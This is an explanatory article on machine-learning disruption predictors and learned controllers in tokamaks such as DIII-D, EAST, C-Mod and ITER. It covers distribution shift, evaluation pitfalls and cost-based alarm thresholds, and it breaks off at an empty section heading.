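# Learned controllers in fusion devices and what they teach about deploying AI under distribution shift

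## What do learned systems do in a tokamak, and what is distribution shift?

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas so that atomic nuclei in the gas can collide and fuse. Fusion in a tokamak takes temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius, at which atoms separate into nuclei and electrons. The resulting gas is called a plasma, and magnets can steer it because its particles carry electric charge. No tokamak supplies electricity yet. Physicists operate them as experiments, in runs called discharges (also shots or pulses) that may last less than a second or many minutes.

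Researchers first used machine learning in tokamaks to warn when a plasma was about to collapse, and for decades they have trained programs to do this on records of past discharges. Since 2022, learned programs have also controlled the magnets and heating of working tokamaks. Both kinds of program are trained on data from earlier experiments, another tokamak or a simulator, rather than from the discharge in progress. How much this matters depends on what the program does and what has changed since training.

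### How a tokamak holds its plasma

A charged particle circles tightly around a magnetic field line and travels freely along it. If the line closes on itself in a ring, the particle never reaches an end where it could escape. Coils around the tokamak's tube produce such a field, running the long way round the ring. But this field is stronger on the inside of the ring than on the outside, which makes particles drift slowly up or down into the wall. To prevent this, a tokamak drives a current of hundreds of thousands or even millions of amperes through the plasma. The current produces a second field, running the short way round, and the two fields combine to form helical field lines. A particle following a helix spends part of its time above the middle of the tube and part below, so the drift cancels.

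Physicists measure the twist at the plasma's edge with the safety factor. For a plasma of round cross-section it is

q = 2πa²B / (μ₀RI),

where R is the major radius (from the centre of the ring to the centre of the tube), a is the minor radius (from the centre of the tube to the plasma's edge), B is the strength of the long-way field, I is the plasma current and μ₀ is a constant of nature. J-TEXT, a medium-sized tokamak in Wuhan, typically runs with R = 1.05 m, a = 0.25 m, B = 2 tesla and I = 200,000 amperes, which gives a q of about 3: a field line goes three times round the ring for each turn round the tube. More current lowers q, and as q approaches 2 large instabilities become likely. So the current that confines the plasma can also help to destroy it.

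Other coils control the plasma's position and shape. Most modern tokamaks stretch the plasma vertically, which improves confinement but makes its vertical position unstable. Unless the coils push the plasma back, a small displacement grows within milliseconds, too fast for a human operator to correct by hand.

### What the control system does in each cycle

The diagnostics, or measuring instruments, work at very different speeds. On DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, magnetic coils measure the plasma current in under a millisecond, a laser instrument measures the average density every millisecond, and profiles of temperature and density from centre to edge arrive about every 20 milliseconds. Instruments that follow fluctuations sample a million times a second. These figures come from *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), which describes PACMAN, a software framework for running learned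 models on the machine. The actuators, which change the plasma, vary as much in speed. Gas valves act within about a millisecond. Beams of fast atoms and microwave heating need about 10 milliseconds, because the system produces intermediate powers by switching them rapidly on and off. The mirrors that aim the microwaves need about 100 milliseconds.

The plasma control system, a set of real-time computers, sits between the two. In each cycle it reads the newest measurements and checks them for faults. It then calculates the plasma's shape and position from the magnetic signals, a step called equilibrium reconstruction. It compares the result with the targets for that moment of the discharge, computes corrections and converts them into voltages and switching times for the hardware. Different processors run different loops because the vertical position must be corrected on a scale of milliseconds,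 while the temperature profile changes over a hundred milliseconds or more.

PACMAN is the top of three control levels and has a target cycle time of 5 to 50 milliseconds. A program at this level may request a total heating power. The middle level can accept or reject the request based on configured limits, and it divides the accepted power among the beams. The lowest level operates the equipment, so a learned program in PACMAN never sets a power supply directly. Separate protections, called interlocks, also block or stop unsafe actions.

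### A disruption, step by step

A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma's confinement and current. Some disruptions begin with a technical fault, and others begin when operators push the plasma close to one of its limits.

The first stage is the precursor, often a growing instability. A common one is the tearing mode, which breaks magnetic field lines inside the plasma and rejoins them into islands that leak heat. The length of the precursor depends on the machine. In *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) defined it as the last 25 milliseconds before the current began to collapse on J-TEXT, and the last 125 on EAST, a larger tokamak in Hefei. They based these windows on the time current takes to spread through each plasma, which increases with the square of the minor radius and decreases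 as the plasma's resistance rises. A predictor has to predict the disruption during this interval or earlier.

The plasma then loses its heat in the thermal quench. For ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) projects that the temperature will fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in about a millisecond. JET, until recently the largest tokamak in Europe, could lose up to 12 megajoules in about that time, according to *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2023). That is an average of up to 12 gigawatts. The heat goes into the surfaces facing the plasma, which can melt even where the armour is tungsten, the metal with the highest melting point. According to ITER's *Disruption mitigation*, the result is long stops for repair.

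The current then dies away in the current quench. A cold plasma conducts badly (a hundredfold drop in temperature raises the resistance about a thousandfold), so it can no longer sustain its current. On JET this stage lasted more than 20 milliseconds and released about another 10 megajoules. The main danger at this stage is the force on the machine's metal structures. A rapidly falling current induces eddy currents in the surrounding metal, and the magnetic field exerts a force on them. If the current falls slowly, the plasma has time to drift up or down into the wall, and part of its current, called the halo current, then flows through the vessel. Designers of a large machine therefore want a current quench that is neither too fast nor too slow. *Fragmentation Analysis of Cryogenic Pellets for Disruption Mitigation* (2022) puts the acceptable range for ITER at 50 to 150 milliseconds.

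Runaway electrons may form during the same stage. The falling current induces a strong electric field around the ring. Collisions slow a fast electron less than a slow one, so an electron above a threshold speed keeps accelerating until it nears the speed of light. It can also knock other electrons past the threshold, and the resulting avalanche can turn much of the plasma current into a narrow beam. The beam deposits its energy in a small area of the wall and can melt deep into it. In Shimada, Sugihara and colleagues' (2006) account of the sequence on ITER, the thermal quench erodes the wall and the exhaust plates at the bottom of the vessel, the current quench and halo currents load the vessel and the blocks that line it, and the runaways damage the innermost wall.

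### Mitigation and avoidance

Operators can respond to a coming disruption with mitigation or avoidance. In mitigation, they accept that the plasma is lost and reduce the damage. In avoidance, they try to prevent the disruption by steering the plasma elsewhere or shutting it down gently. Boyer, Rea and colleagues (2022), in *Control and machine learning algorithms for disruption avoidance and proximity control*, compare mitigation to an airbag, and avoidance to swerving, choosing another road or driving home.

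To limit the damage from disruptions, ITER will use injectors that fire pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon, each the size of a wine cork, at more than 1,800 kilometres an hour against a sloping surface, which shatters them just before they enter the plasma. ITER expects the fragments to turn the plasma's stored energy into radiation, which spreads the heat over a much larger area. It is less certain that this will also prevent runaway electrons. Earlier simulations of ITER's full-current deuterium-tritium plasmas, the kind meant to produce fusion power, gave runaway currents above a million amperes even with pellets. In *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models*, Votta, Artola and colleagues (2026) found an injection scheme that keeps the current tolerable, again in simulation. Experiments on present tokamaks cannot settle the question, because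 their results do not extrapolate simply to a plasma of ITER's size. A timely warning is necessary for mitigation on ITER but may not be sufficient.

Boyer and colleagues separate symptoms from causes, and avoidance requires information about causes. A plasma that has already moved far from mid-height shows a symptom, which is enough to trigger mitigation. The cause is that displacements grow faster than the power supplies can correct, and an operator can remove it beforehand by making the plasma less elongated. A detection program should therefore use every measurement that helps, while an avoidance program should rely mainly on quantities that the actuators can change predictably. High accuracy at detection is no evidence that a program will be useful for avoidance.

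### Three jobs for a learned system

The simplest job for a learned system is to raise an alarm. A disruption predictor computes a score from recent measurements and issues a warning if the score crosses a threshold. A fixed procedure then responds to the warning.

In the second job, the learned program informs a conventional controller. The program is often a surrogate, a fast imitation of a slow physics calculation. For example, the code NUBEAM takes minutes to compute how heating beams affect a plasma. Boyer and colleagues report that a neural network trained to imitate it takes about 100 microseconds per sample, which is fast enough for use during a discharge. The controller then chooses the commands by rules that engineers can inspect. An error in the surrogate can still affect the plasma, but only through those rules and any limits they contain.

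The third job is to command the actuators directly. The learned program takes in measurements and outputs commands, and it is usually trained by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. For example, the task might be to hold a plasma at mid-height (the numbers here are invented). Every tenth of a millisecond, the program receives an observation, made up of the magnetic readings and coil currents, and returns an action, which is a voltage for each coil. A simulator solves the equations for the plasma and coils to work out where the plasma moves and what the instruments would then read. A reward function scores the result, say as minus the square of the displacement in centimetres, so that a plasma 2 cm too high scores −4, with −1,000 for hitting the wall. The policy is the function from observations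 to actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight. Because the sum includes later rewards, training can favour an action that worsens the plasma's position now but improves it later. After many thousands of simulated discharges, engineers freeze the network and load it into the control system. They train in a simulator because early policies fail constantly, and on a real tokamak each failure could be a disruption.

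### What distribution shift means

Let x stand for the inputs to a learned program and y for the outcome that matters. For an alarm, x is a stretch of measurements and y is whether a disruption follows. The training data have some joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution is different in use. Since

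p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x),

the difference can lie in p(x), how often each input occurs, in p(y | x), how likely each outcome is given the input, or in both.

Suppose experimenters start running a tokamak at higher density, with the same wall, instruments and physics. Any given set of readings implies the same risk as before, but readings that were rare in the training data are now common. Only p(x) has changed, and that can be enough to make a predictor less accurate. Imagine a predictor that errs on 2% of low-density discharges and 20% of high-density ones. If 90% of the training discharges had low density, its average error on them was 3.8%. If 70% of the new discharges have high density, its average error rises to 14.6%.

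Replacing carbon wall tiles with tungsten ones can change p(y | x). Tungsten atoms that reach the core of the plasma radiate away far more heat than carbon atoms do, so the same current, density and magnetic signals may precede a collapse when they did not before. If x includes a measurement of radiation from the core, part of this change becomes a shift in p(x), and the program at least has an input that reflects it. The type of shift therefore depends partly on which measurements the program receives.

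Operators can detect a change in p(x) from the measurements alone, before they know how the discharges end. To detect a change in p(y | x), they need to see the outcomes, and they learn the most about disruptions from discharges that disrupt.

For a controller, x is the plasma's present state and the command, and y is the next state. A simulator that gets the plasma's response wrong has the wrong p(y | x). This is one source of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the machine. A controller also affects its own p(x), because its commands help determine the next state. A small error can therefore move the plasma into conditions that training hardly covered, where larger errors are likely.

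### Why a new device usually brings both

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why predictors lose accuracy on a new tokamak. First, the sensors differ in hardware, position and noise, which changes the distribution of the inputs, p(x). Second, the physics differs. On ITER, for example, fusion reactions will heat the plasma from within and impurities will build up differently, so some disruptions will have causes that no existing record contains. Treating the sensor differences as a change in p(x) alone, as they do, slightly oversimplifies the problem. If a coil on the new machine gives twice the voltage for the same magnetic change, a given voltage also corresponds to a different disruption risk.

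The study's two machines, EAST and J-TEXT, differ in several ways at once. EAST has a major radius of 1.85 m, compared with 1.05 m for J-TEXT, carries roughly 450,000 amperes rather than 200,000, and runs for about 10 seconds rather than less than one. Their plasmas also meet the wall differently. The precursor window is 125 milliseconds on EAST and 25 on J-TEXT, so a pattern that leaves ample time on EAST could leave very little on J-TEXT.

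Learning theory offers a bound on the damage. In its usual form,

error on the target device ≤ error on the source device + distance between their inputs + λ,

where the source device supplied the training data, the target device is the new one, and λ is the combined error of the best single predictor for both. Liu and colleagues design their method around the first two terms, and bring the inputs of the two machines closer together by mathematical alignment. Alignment cannot guarantee a small λ. If the same readings mean safety on one tokamak and danger on the other, no single predictor does well on both, however similar the inputs look.

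The table lists eight tokamaks that have supplied the main evidence on learned systems or are due to use them. Two of them, ITER and SPARC, are still under construction. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that ITER's crew had installed seven of the nine segments of its core by 26 November 2026. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2035 as the date for fusion operation with deuterium alone. SPARC belongs to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), published on the company's blog in August 2026, said operation would start "in coming months", while OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion installs first of 18 magnets in SPARC reactor* gives 2027 as the target for first plasma. DIII-D's *Research Opportunity Forum* invites proposals for experiments in the 2027 fiscal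 year.

| Tokamak | Place | Major radius | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | Lausanne, Switzerland | 0.88 m | Research device since 1992 |
| J-TEXT | Wuhan, China | 1.05 m | Research device since 2007 |
| DIII-D | San Diego, USA | 1.67 m | Research device; inviting proposals for 2027 |
| HL-3 | Chengdu, China | 1.78 m | Research device; first plasma in 2020 |
| EAST | Hefei, China | 1.85 m | Research device since 2006 |
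| SPARC | Devens, USA | 1.85 m | Under construction; first plasma due in 2027 |
| JET | Culham, UK | 2.96 m | Closed; last plasma in December 2023 |
| ITER | Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, France | 6.2 m | Under construction; seven of nine core segments in place |

Tokamaks of similar size can differ greatly in current and magnetic field. SPARC and EAST have the same major radius, but SPARC's design current of 8.7 million amperes, listed in the encyclopedia entry *SPARC (tokamak)*, is about nineteen times the typical EAST value given by Liu and colleagues, and its top magnetic field is about eight times as strong. ITER also differs from every earlier tokamak in scale, with more than ten times the plasma volume of JET, according to *Disruption mitigation researchers investigate design options* (Uhran, 2013). The existing records are therefore least representative of SPARC and ITER, the two machines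 where a disruption would be most expensive.

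## How does a disruption predictor turn measurements into an alarm?

The simplest disruption alarm compares one magnetic signal with a fixed limit and involves no learning. A tearing mode normally rotates with the plasma, so nearby coils pick up an oscillating field. As the mode's islands grow, they induce currents in the wall that slow them down, and small misalignments of the magnets can then hold the mode still, or "lock" it. Its field becomes a steady distortion that goes through one cycle around the ring (n = 1). Many locked modes end in a disruption, so an engineer can set the alarm to trigger when the ratio of this steady field to the main magnetic field exceeds a chosen value.

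A threshold of this kind addresses about half of the disruptions on DIII-D. *Progress on applying machine learning to disruption prediction* (Granetz, Rea and colleagues, 2019) reports a manual review of more than 250 disruptions from 2015 and 2016, in which a locked mode was the first precursor in 132. Another 54 began with a burst of radiation or a fragment of material entering the plasma, and 18 began when the heating went off. A mode may still lock later in these cases, but that leaves less time to respond. The proportion also depends on the experiments being run, because 79% of the locked-mode disruptions occurred in runs that studied such instabilities or deliberately applied magnetic perturbations.

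### From measurements to a score

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built predictors that combine many signals, training them separately for DIII-D, EAST and Alcator C-Mod. C-Mod, which MIT operated until 2016, was a compact tokamak with a strong magnetic field and a major radius of 0.68 m. Tinguely, Montes and colleagues (2019) applied the predictor to three C-Mod discharges in *An application of survival analysis to disruption prediction via Random Forests*. In one of them, discharge 1140226013, the current stayed at 800,000 amperes while the density rose and the magnetic field fell from 5.3 to 3.9 tesla, which lowered q at the edge to about 3. A mode locked at about 1.0 second, and the plasma disrupted at about 1.4 seconds.

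A disruption predictor's inputs have to be available while the discharge is running. *Initial Results of a Machine Learning-based Real Time Disruption Predictor on DIII-D*, by Rea, Erickson and colleagues, describes a predictor that takes nine numbers. Four are the locked-mode signal, q near the edge, the gap between the actual and programmed plasma current, and the density as a fraction of the Greenwald limit, an empirical ceiling proportional to the current divided by the square of the minor radius. The other five describe the plasma's pressure, stored energy, current distribution and temperature profile, and the voltage that drives the current.

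These signals arrive at different rates, so the program keeps the last value of each until a new one comes in. It doesn't interpolate between neighbouring values, because that would use measurements that had not yet arrived. Relying on old values can make the predictions worse. In the EAST records used in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026), new measurements came every 100 milliseconds, so an input could be that old when the program used it.

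The signals also have very different numerical ranges, so engineers usually normalise them for a neural network by subtracting each signal's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. The MIT predictors don't need normalisation because they only compare each signal with cut-off values. They also treat every time slice separately, so whether a signal is rising or falling doesn't affect their output unless an input describes it. Other predictors take in a stretch of time. The EAST predictor in Chen, Wang and colleagues' (2026) *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* uses 11 signals over 50 milliseconds, with one value per millisecond, or 550 numbers at a time.

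Training requires a correct answer for every slice, but the archive records only whether and when a discharge disrupted. Rea and colleagues labelled the last 350 milliseconds before each disruption "close to disruption" and all other slices, including those from non-disruptive discharges, "far". This boundary, called the class time, is a convention. With the 325 milliseconds used for C-Mod, the boundary falls at about 1.08 seconds in discharge 1140226013, so the first slices with a locked mode count as "far". When a disruption develops in 20 milliseconds, most of the "close" slices contain no sign of it. Chen and colleagues use a gradual label instead, which is 0 until 200 milliseconds before the disruption, passes one half at 100 milliseconds and is 1 for the last 10.

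The MIT group used a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the density is above 80% of the Greenwald limit. Training chooses the cut-off that best separates "close" from "far" slices, then splits each resulting subset again until every subset contains only one kind. A single tree grown this far also fits chance patterns in its training data, so the group grew 500 trees on different random samples and averaged their votes. If 400 trees vote "close", the score, which the group calls the disruptivity, is 0.8. In the C-Mod discharge, the disruptivity stayed low until about 1.0 second and was near 1 about 200 milliseconds before the disruption.

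### From scores to one alarm

Designers usually require a high score to persist before the alarm goes off, because an alarm at the first high score would go off far too often. If a safe discharge has 500 slices and each has an independent 1% chance of a falsely high score, 99% of safe discharges would have at least one. Real errors come in clusters, which lowers this figure. On C-Mod, the disruptivity had to rise above 0.35 and then stay above 0.05 for 5 milliseconds. The lower second threshold kept a brief dip below 0.35 from restarting the count. Discharge 1140226013 met this condition more than 325 milliseconds before it disrupted.

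The same rule failed on Tinguely and colleagues' other two discharges. In one, impurities entered the plasma and the score jumped only about 20 milliseconds before the disruption. In the other, experimenters tried to lock a mode using magnetic fields from coils. No mode locked and the plasma shut down normally, but the disruptivity had passed 0.35, probably in part because the magnetic sensors picked up the coils' field.

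The threshold, the persistence time and the class time affect one another, so *Cross Validation and Interpretation of a Machine-Learning based Disruption Predictor on DIII-D* (Montes, Rea and Granetz, 2018) chose them together. The training data was divided into five parts, and the predictor was trained on four and used to simulate alarms on the fifth, with each part held out in turn. The best combination was a threshold of 0.65, a persistence time of 5 milliseconds and a class time of 325 milliseconds. On separate test discharges, the alarm came more than 40 milliseconds before 27 of 36 disruptions and went off in 2 of 217 non-disruptive discharges.

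They compared the combinations by F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, here 27/29 = 0.93. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate, here 27/36 = 0.75. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.83.

F1 is 1 for a perfect predictor and falls towards 0 if either fraction is small. It gives a missed disruption and a false alarm equal weight, regardless of how much harm each causes.

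### Which signals raised the alarm

A forest's score can be split into contributions from its inputs. At the top of a tree, the "close" slices make up some share of the training data. Each question leads to a smaller group with a different share, and the method credits the change to the signal in that question. Adding up the changes along the path and averaging over the trees gives

disruptivity = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₉,

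where b is the average starting share and each c is the contribution of one signal, positive or negative. In DIII-D discharge 175552, the disruptivity passed 0.6 more than 150 milliseconds before the disruption, and the largest contributions came from the locked-mode signal, the density fraction and q. These were also the three most important signals in training, with 20%, 17% and 18% of the total. The forest therefore relies heavily on the same signal as the simple threshold, but most of its information comes from elsewhere.

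It is harder to say how much this adds in practice, because both alarms would have to run on the same discharges. *AI-accelerated fusion* (Rea, 2026) reports such a comparison for a different simple threshold, the Greenwald fraction. A learned risk formula for density-limit events gave a quarter as many false positives as the Greenwald fraction in the plasma's ordinary confinement regime, and half as many in its high-confinement regime.

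Examining individual alarms also helps explain errors. Granetz and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 7% for their forest. The rate fell to about 5% when they excluded minor disruptions and heat losses from which the plasma recovered, though an operator might well want to know about these events. They estimated that removing the coils' own field from the locked-mode signal could lower the rate to about 3%.

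A signal's contribution shows how the forest calculated its score, but it may not identify the physical cause, which must be known to avoid the disruption. For example, if excessive density produces a locked mode, the locked-mode signal may contribute most to the score even though the remedy is to lower the density.

### One method, three machines

The forests performed very differently across tokamaks when the group scored them slice by slice. Montes, Rea and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.71 on EAST and 0.50 on C-Mod in *Cross-validation of a machine learning disruption predictor on EAST and Alcator C-Mod*. In *Machine learning for disruption warning on Alcator C-Mod, DIII-D, and EAST Tokamaks*, Granetz, Xiao and colleagues (2018) found that the share of disruptive slices classified correctly ranged from 35% on C-Mod to 74% on DIII-D. They concluded that a universal alarm "may be problematic",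 which would matter for ITER, where collecting a large set of disruptions may never be feasible.

They gave two reasons. First, machines differ in which signals change before a disruption and how they change. Second, the timescales differ, and on C-Mod it was hard to predict a disruption more than a few milliseconds ahead. Later figures from the MIT group support the second reason. On C-Mod, the share of disruptions detected fell from about 75% with 1 millisecond of warning to about 25% with 20 milliseconds, at a false-positive rate of about 2%. An ensemble of 32 recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier time slices, detected about 94% and 55% at the same warning times, but its false-positive rate was about 6%, so some of the gain may come from a more sensitive setting.

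*Disruption prediction investigations using Machine Learning tools on DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod* is too harsh when it calls its C-Mod predictions "comparable to random guesses" for having a recall of only 0.47. A coin toss would find half of the disruptive slices but also flag half of the safe ones, while the random forests classified more than 97% of all slices correctly.

The difference largely disappears when results are counted per discharge. The journal article that followed, *Machine learning for disruption warnings on Alcator C-Mod, DIII-D, and EAST*, reports similar detection rates of about 80–90% on all three machines after optimisation. One sustained run of high scores is enough to detect a disruption, even if the forest misses most of the "close" slices. Performance on individual slices therefore mainly reflects how early and how consistently the signs of a disruption appear. Late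 or inconsistent signs still limit what an alarm can achieve, and Montes (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Prediction and Avoidance of Disruptions in Tokamak Plasmas*, again found that the best achievable prediction performance was lower on C-Mod than on the other two machines.

C-Mod's short warning times are weak evidence about warning times on ITER. Slow precursors tend to last longer in a plasma with a larger minor radius, and ITER's is 2 m, compared with 0.22 m on C-Mod. This trend may not hold for disruptions caused by a fragment falling from the wall.

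### The probability of a disruption within a given time

A disruptivity of 0.8 does not distinguish a disruption 10 milliseconds away from one 300 milliseconds away. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to estimate how long patients will live, addresses this directly. Let S(H | t) be the probability that a plasma running at time t survives for a further time H. If h is the hazard, the rate of disruption at each moment given survival until then,

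S(H | t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with u running from t to t + H,

and the risk of a disruption within the horizon H is 1 − S(H | t).

Tinguely and colleagues calculated this risk from the existing forest. They assumed that in a "close" slice the disruption is equally likely at any moment within the class time T. The chance of a disruption in the next short step δ is then the disruptivity D multiplied by δ/T, and the chance of surviving n steps is approximately

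S(nδ | t) = [1 − D₀δ/T] × [1 − D₁δ/T] × … × [1 − Dₙ₋₁δ/T].

The future values of D are unknown, so they extended the recent trend as a straight line.

Suppose all 500 trees vote "close" and continue to do so, with δ = 1 millisecond and T = 325. The risk of a disruption is then 12% within 40 milliseconds and 63% within 325 milliseconds. The short-term risk is low despite the unanimous vote because the labels never separated the last 40 milliseconds from the rest. In the C-Mod trials, one criterion based on this calculation, the expected remaining lifetime, avoided the false alarm. In the discharge with the late warning, the method might have given no alarm at all.

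Newer survival models learn the timing from the data. If a disruption follows after a time R, training raises the probability density the model assigns to R. If the discharge ends safely after R, training raises the probability the model assigns to surviving at least that long. Koshizuka and Yaguchi compared two such neural models with simpler predictors trained only to predict whether a disruption would occur within a fixed horizon. The best fixed-horizon predictor outperformed both survival models on C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST, probably because a survival model has to fit every slice, and most slices lie far from any disruption and contain few signs of its timing. But a fixed-horizon predictor gives little information beyond its horizon, so engineers need to know before training how much warning they want.

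### How a test can flatter a predictor

Neighbouring slices of a discharge are almost identical, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, a program can score well by recognising the discharge. *Investigation of Machine Learning Techniques for Disruption Prediction Using JET Data* (2023) took three samples from each disruptive discharge and divided them at random, so the same discharge could appear in both sets. It also trained only on disruptive discharges, taking its "safe" examples from at least a second before the disruption. Its purpose was to compare methods, but its scores are a poor guide to how an alarm would perform in service. Keeping all the slices of a discharge in the same set removes the most direct leak. Similar discharges from the same day's experiment can still end up in different sets, which is a reason to test on later campaigns.

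The mix of discharges and the required warning time can change the result even when the predictor stays the same. Imagine one that eventually detects 90% of disruptions and gives a false alarm in 4% of safe discharges:

| Test | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 disruptive and 100 safe discharges | 90 | 10 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 50 disruptive and 950 safe discharges | 45 | 5 | 38 | 0.68 |
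| The same 1,000, but 15 alarms come too late to use | 30 | 20 | 38 | 0.51 |

Accuracy per slice is even less informative. If each of the 1,000 discharges has 500 slices, and the last 30 slices of each disruptive discharge count as "close", a program that never gives an alarm is right on 99.7% of slices.

Some tests of disruption predictors use the time at which a discharge ended, which no operator knows in advance. Koshizuka and Yaguchi discuss a convolutional network with a published AUC of about 0.97 on C-Mod. The AUC is the probability that a random disruptive discharge scores higher than a random safe one. The original test cut each discharge 40 milliseconds before its end and computed one score there, so it did not count false peaks earlier in safe discharges. In operation, those peaks would have set off the alarm.

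Test sets can also leave out many disruptions. The MIT group trained its forests only on the flat-top, the middle part of a discharge in which the current is held steady, and excluded disruptions caused by hardware faults. By July 2018, the forest had run live during more than 850 discharges on DIII-D, of which 6% disrupted in the flat-top and 28% while the current was being ramped down. More than four in five of these disruptions were therefore outside the forest's intended range. Ramp-down disruptions usually do less harm because the plasma carries less current and heat by then, but a detection rate for the flat-top does not include them.

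### Recent results on single machines

*A real-time machine learning-based disruption predictor in DIII-D* (2019) covers live operation over more than 900 discharges. It reports that the forest could detect almost all disruptions a few hundred milliseconds ahead, but only with many false alarms. The forest did not meet ITER's requirement of a success rate above 95%.

Koshizuka and Yaguchi's 2026 comparison uses a stricter test than most. It keeps whole discharges together, sets the threshold on separate data so that about 1% of safe discharges trigger false alarms, and requires 40 milliseconds of warning. The best average F1 was 0.31 on C-Mod, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.78 on EAST, so C-Mod was again the hardest machine. These scores are partly due to severe counting, which used no persistence time and treated each repeated alarm in a discharge as false, although in practice the first would already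 have triggered the response. The variation between training runs is more worrying. On DIII-D, three runs of the best method that differed only in random seed gave F1 scores of 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61, so a good score from a single run may be luck.

*Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different task on ADITYA, a small tokamak in India whose discharges last about 120 milliseconds. Its forest model uses only the first 20 to 50 milliseconds to predict whether a discharge will disrupt at all, so that operators can decide whether to switch on a power-supply stage that prolongs the discharge. The best AUC was 0.87. Disruptive discharges made up 46% of the data, and precision would be lower on a machine where they are rarer.

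Chen and colleagues report the highest figures of the three 2026 studies. Their EAST predictor detected 22 of 24 disruptions at least 10 milliseconds ahead and gave false alarms in 2 of 73 safe discharges, for an F1 of 0.92. Because the test included so few disruptions, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 73% to 99%. The average warning time was 713 milliseconds, although the training labels treat everything earlier than 200 milliseconds before a disruption as safe. Some of the alarms raised before that 200-millisecond window may have responded to real early signs, and others may have been false alarms in discharges that happened to disrupt later. On a separate set of EAST discharges, the detection rate fell to 75% and the false-alarm rate rose to 10.5%.

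## What do false alarms and missed disruptions cost?

The F1 score weights missed disruptions and false alarms equally, which may be reasonable on a small tokamak. On ITER, however, a missed disruption could damage the machine, while a false alarm mainly wastes a discharge. To choose an alarm threshold, engineers therefore need to estimate the harm from each kind of error as well as the probability of a disruption.

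### The cost of each outcome

An unmitigated disruption does the most harm. Putvinski warned in 2010 that even a few at high stored energy would be extremely serious for the lifetime of ITER's components. The harm increases steeply with the plasma current, because the plasma's magnetic energy is proportional to the square of the current. At 7.5 million amperes, ITER's plasma will hold about a quarter of the magnetic energy it will hold at the full 15 million. According to Pautasso (2016), disruptions on ITER need mitigation above a given current and thermal energy.

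The damage a disruption can do also depends on the wall material. Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025) explain in *The new ITER baseline, research plan and open R&D issues* that the beryllium wall in ITER's earlier design needed very efficient mitigation at plasma currents above about 7 million amperes. Molten beryllium could have moved and changed the paths of the currents induced in the wall, which could then have failed mechanically. ITER has since switched to tungsten, which is more heat-resistant.

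Mitigation reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. *The ITER Disruption Mitigation Strategy* (Lehnen, Jachmich and Kruezi, 2020) gives a limit of 20 megajoules for the heat that the plasma may conduct to the wall and exhaust plates during a mitigated disruption. That is more than JET's plasma could lose in an unmitigated one. Radiated heat can also damage the wall because it falls unevenly. The 2020 design allowed the hottest spot to receive up to four times the average, which implied superficial melting at high energies. Simulations also suggested that the large amounts of hydrogen intended to prevent runaway electrons might sometimes help them form.

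If a false alarm fires the pellets, a healthy plasma goes through the same violent shutdown, with similar wear, and the experimenters lose the rest of the discharge. A planned ITER test of tritium production requires a discharge every 30 minutes, each with 300 seconds of fusion burn. A false-positive rate of 5% would end one of these discharges about every ten hours of operation, and the operators would then need time to pump out the injected gas and restart.

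### When an alarm is worth raising

Let M be the cost of a missed disruption, m the cost of a mitigated one and F the cost of a false alarm. F includes the wear from the pellets and the lost discharge. Those losses are also part of m, along with any damage the pellets fail to prevent, so m is usually somewhat larger than F. Raising no alarm during a healthy discharge costs nothing.

If p is the probability that a disruption will follow without intervention, the expected costs are

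alarm: pm + (1 − p)F

silence: pM.

The alarm is cheaper when pm + (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M − m).

With F = 1, m = 2 and M = 50, the threshold is 1/49, or about 2%. If the probability of a disruption is just above this threshold, an operator with these costs should end the discharge, even though it would probably have continued safely. The table shows how the threshold changes with the costs, which are all invented.

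| Situation | F | m | M | Raise the alarm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1 | 2 | 50 | 2% |
| Small machine that disruptions barely harm | 1 | 2 | 5 | 25% |
| Costlier machine | 1 | 2 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Harsher mitigation | 9 | 10 | 50 | 18% |
| Mitigation that does not help | 1 | 50 | 50 | never |

Harsher mitigation raises the threshold mainly because it makes false alarms more harmful. Better pellets would therefore let operators act on weaker evidence, even with the same predictor.

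A threshold chosen to maximise F1 can be far from the one that minimises cost. If a predictor's scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. The random forest reached an F1 of 0.83 on DIII-D, which would put this threshold at about 42%, roughly twenty times the base-case threshold.

The derivation compares acting now with never acting. But a real predictor updates its score every few milliseconds, so waiting for another measurement may be better while the pellets still have time to arrive. The formula applies most directly at the last moment when the pellets can be launched and still arrive in time.

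### Why most alarms can be false

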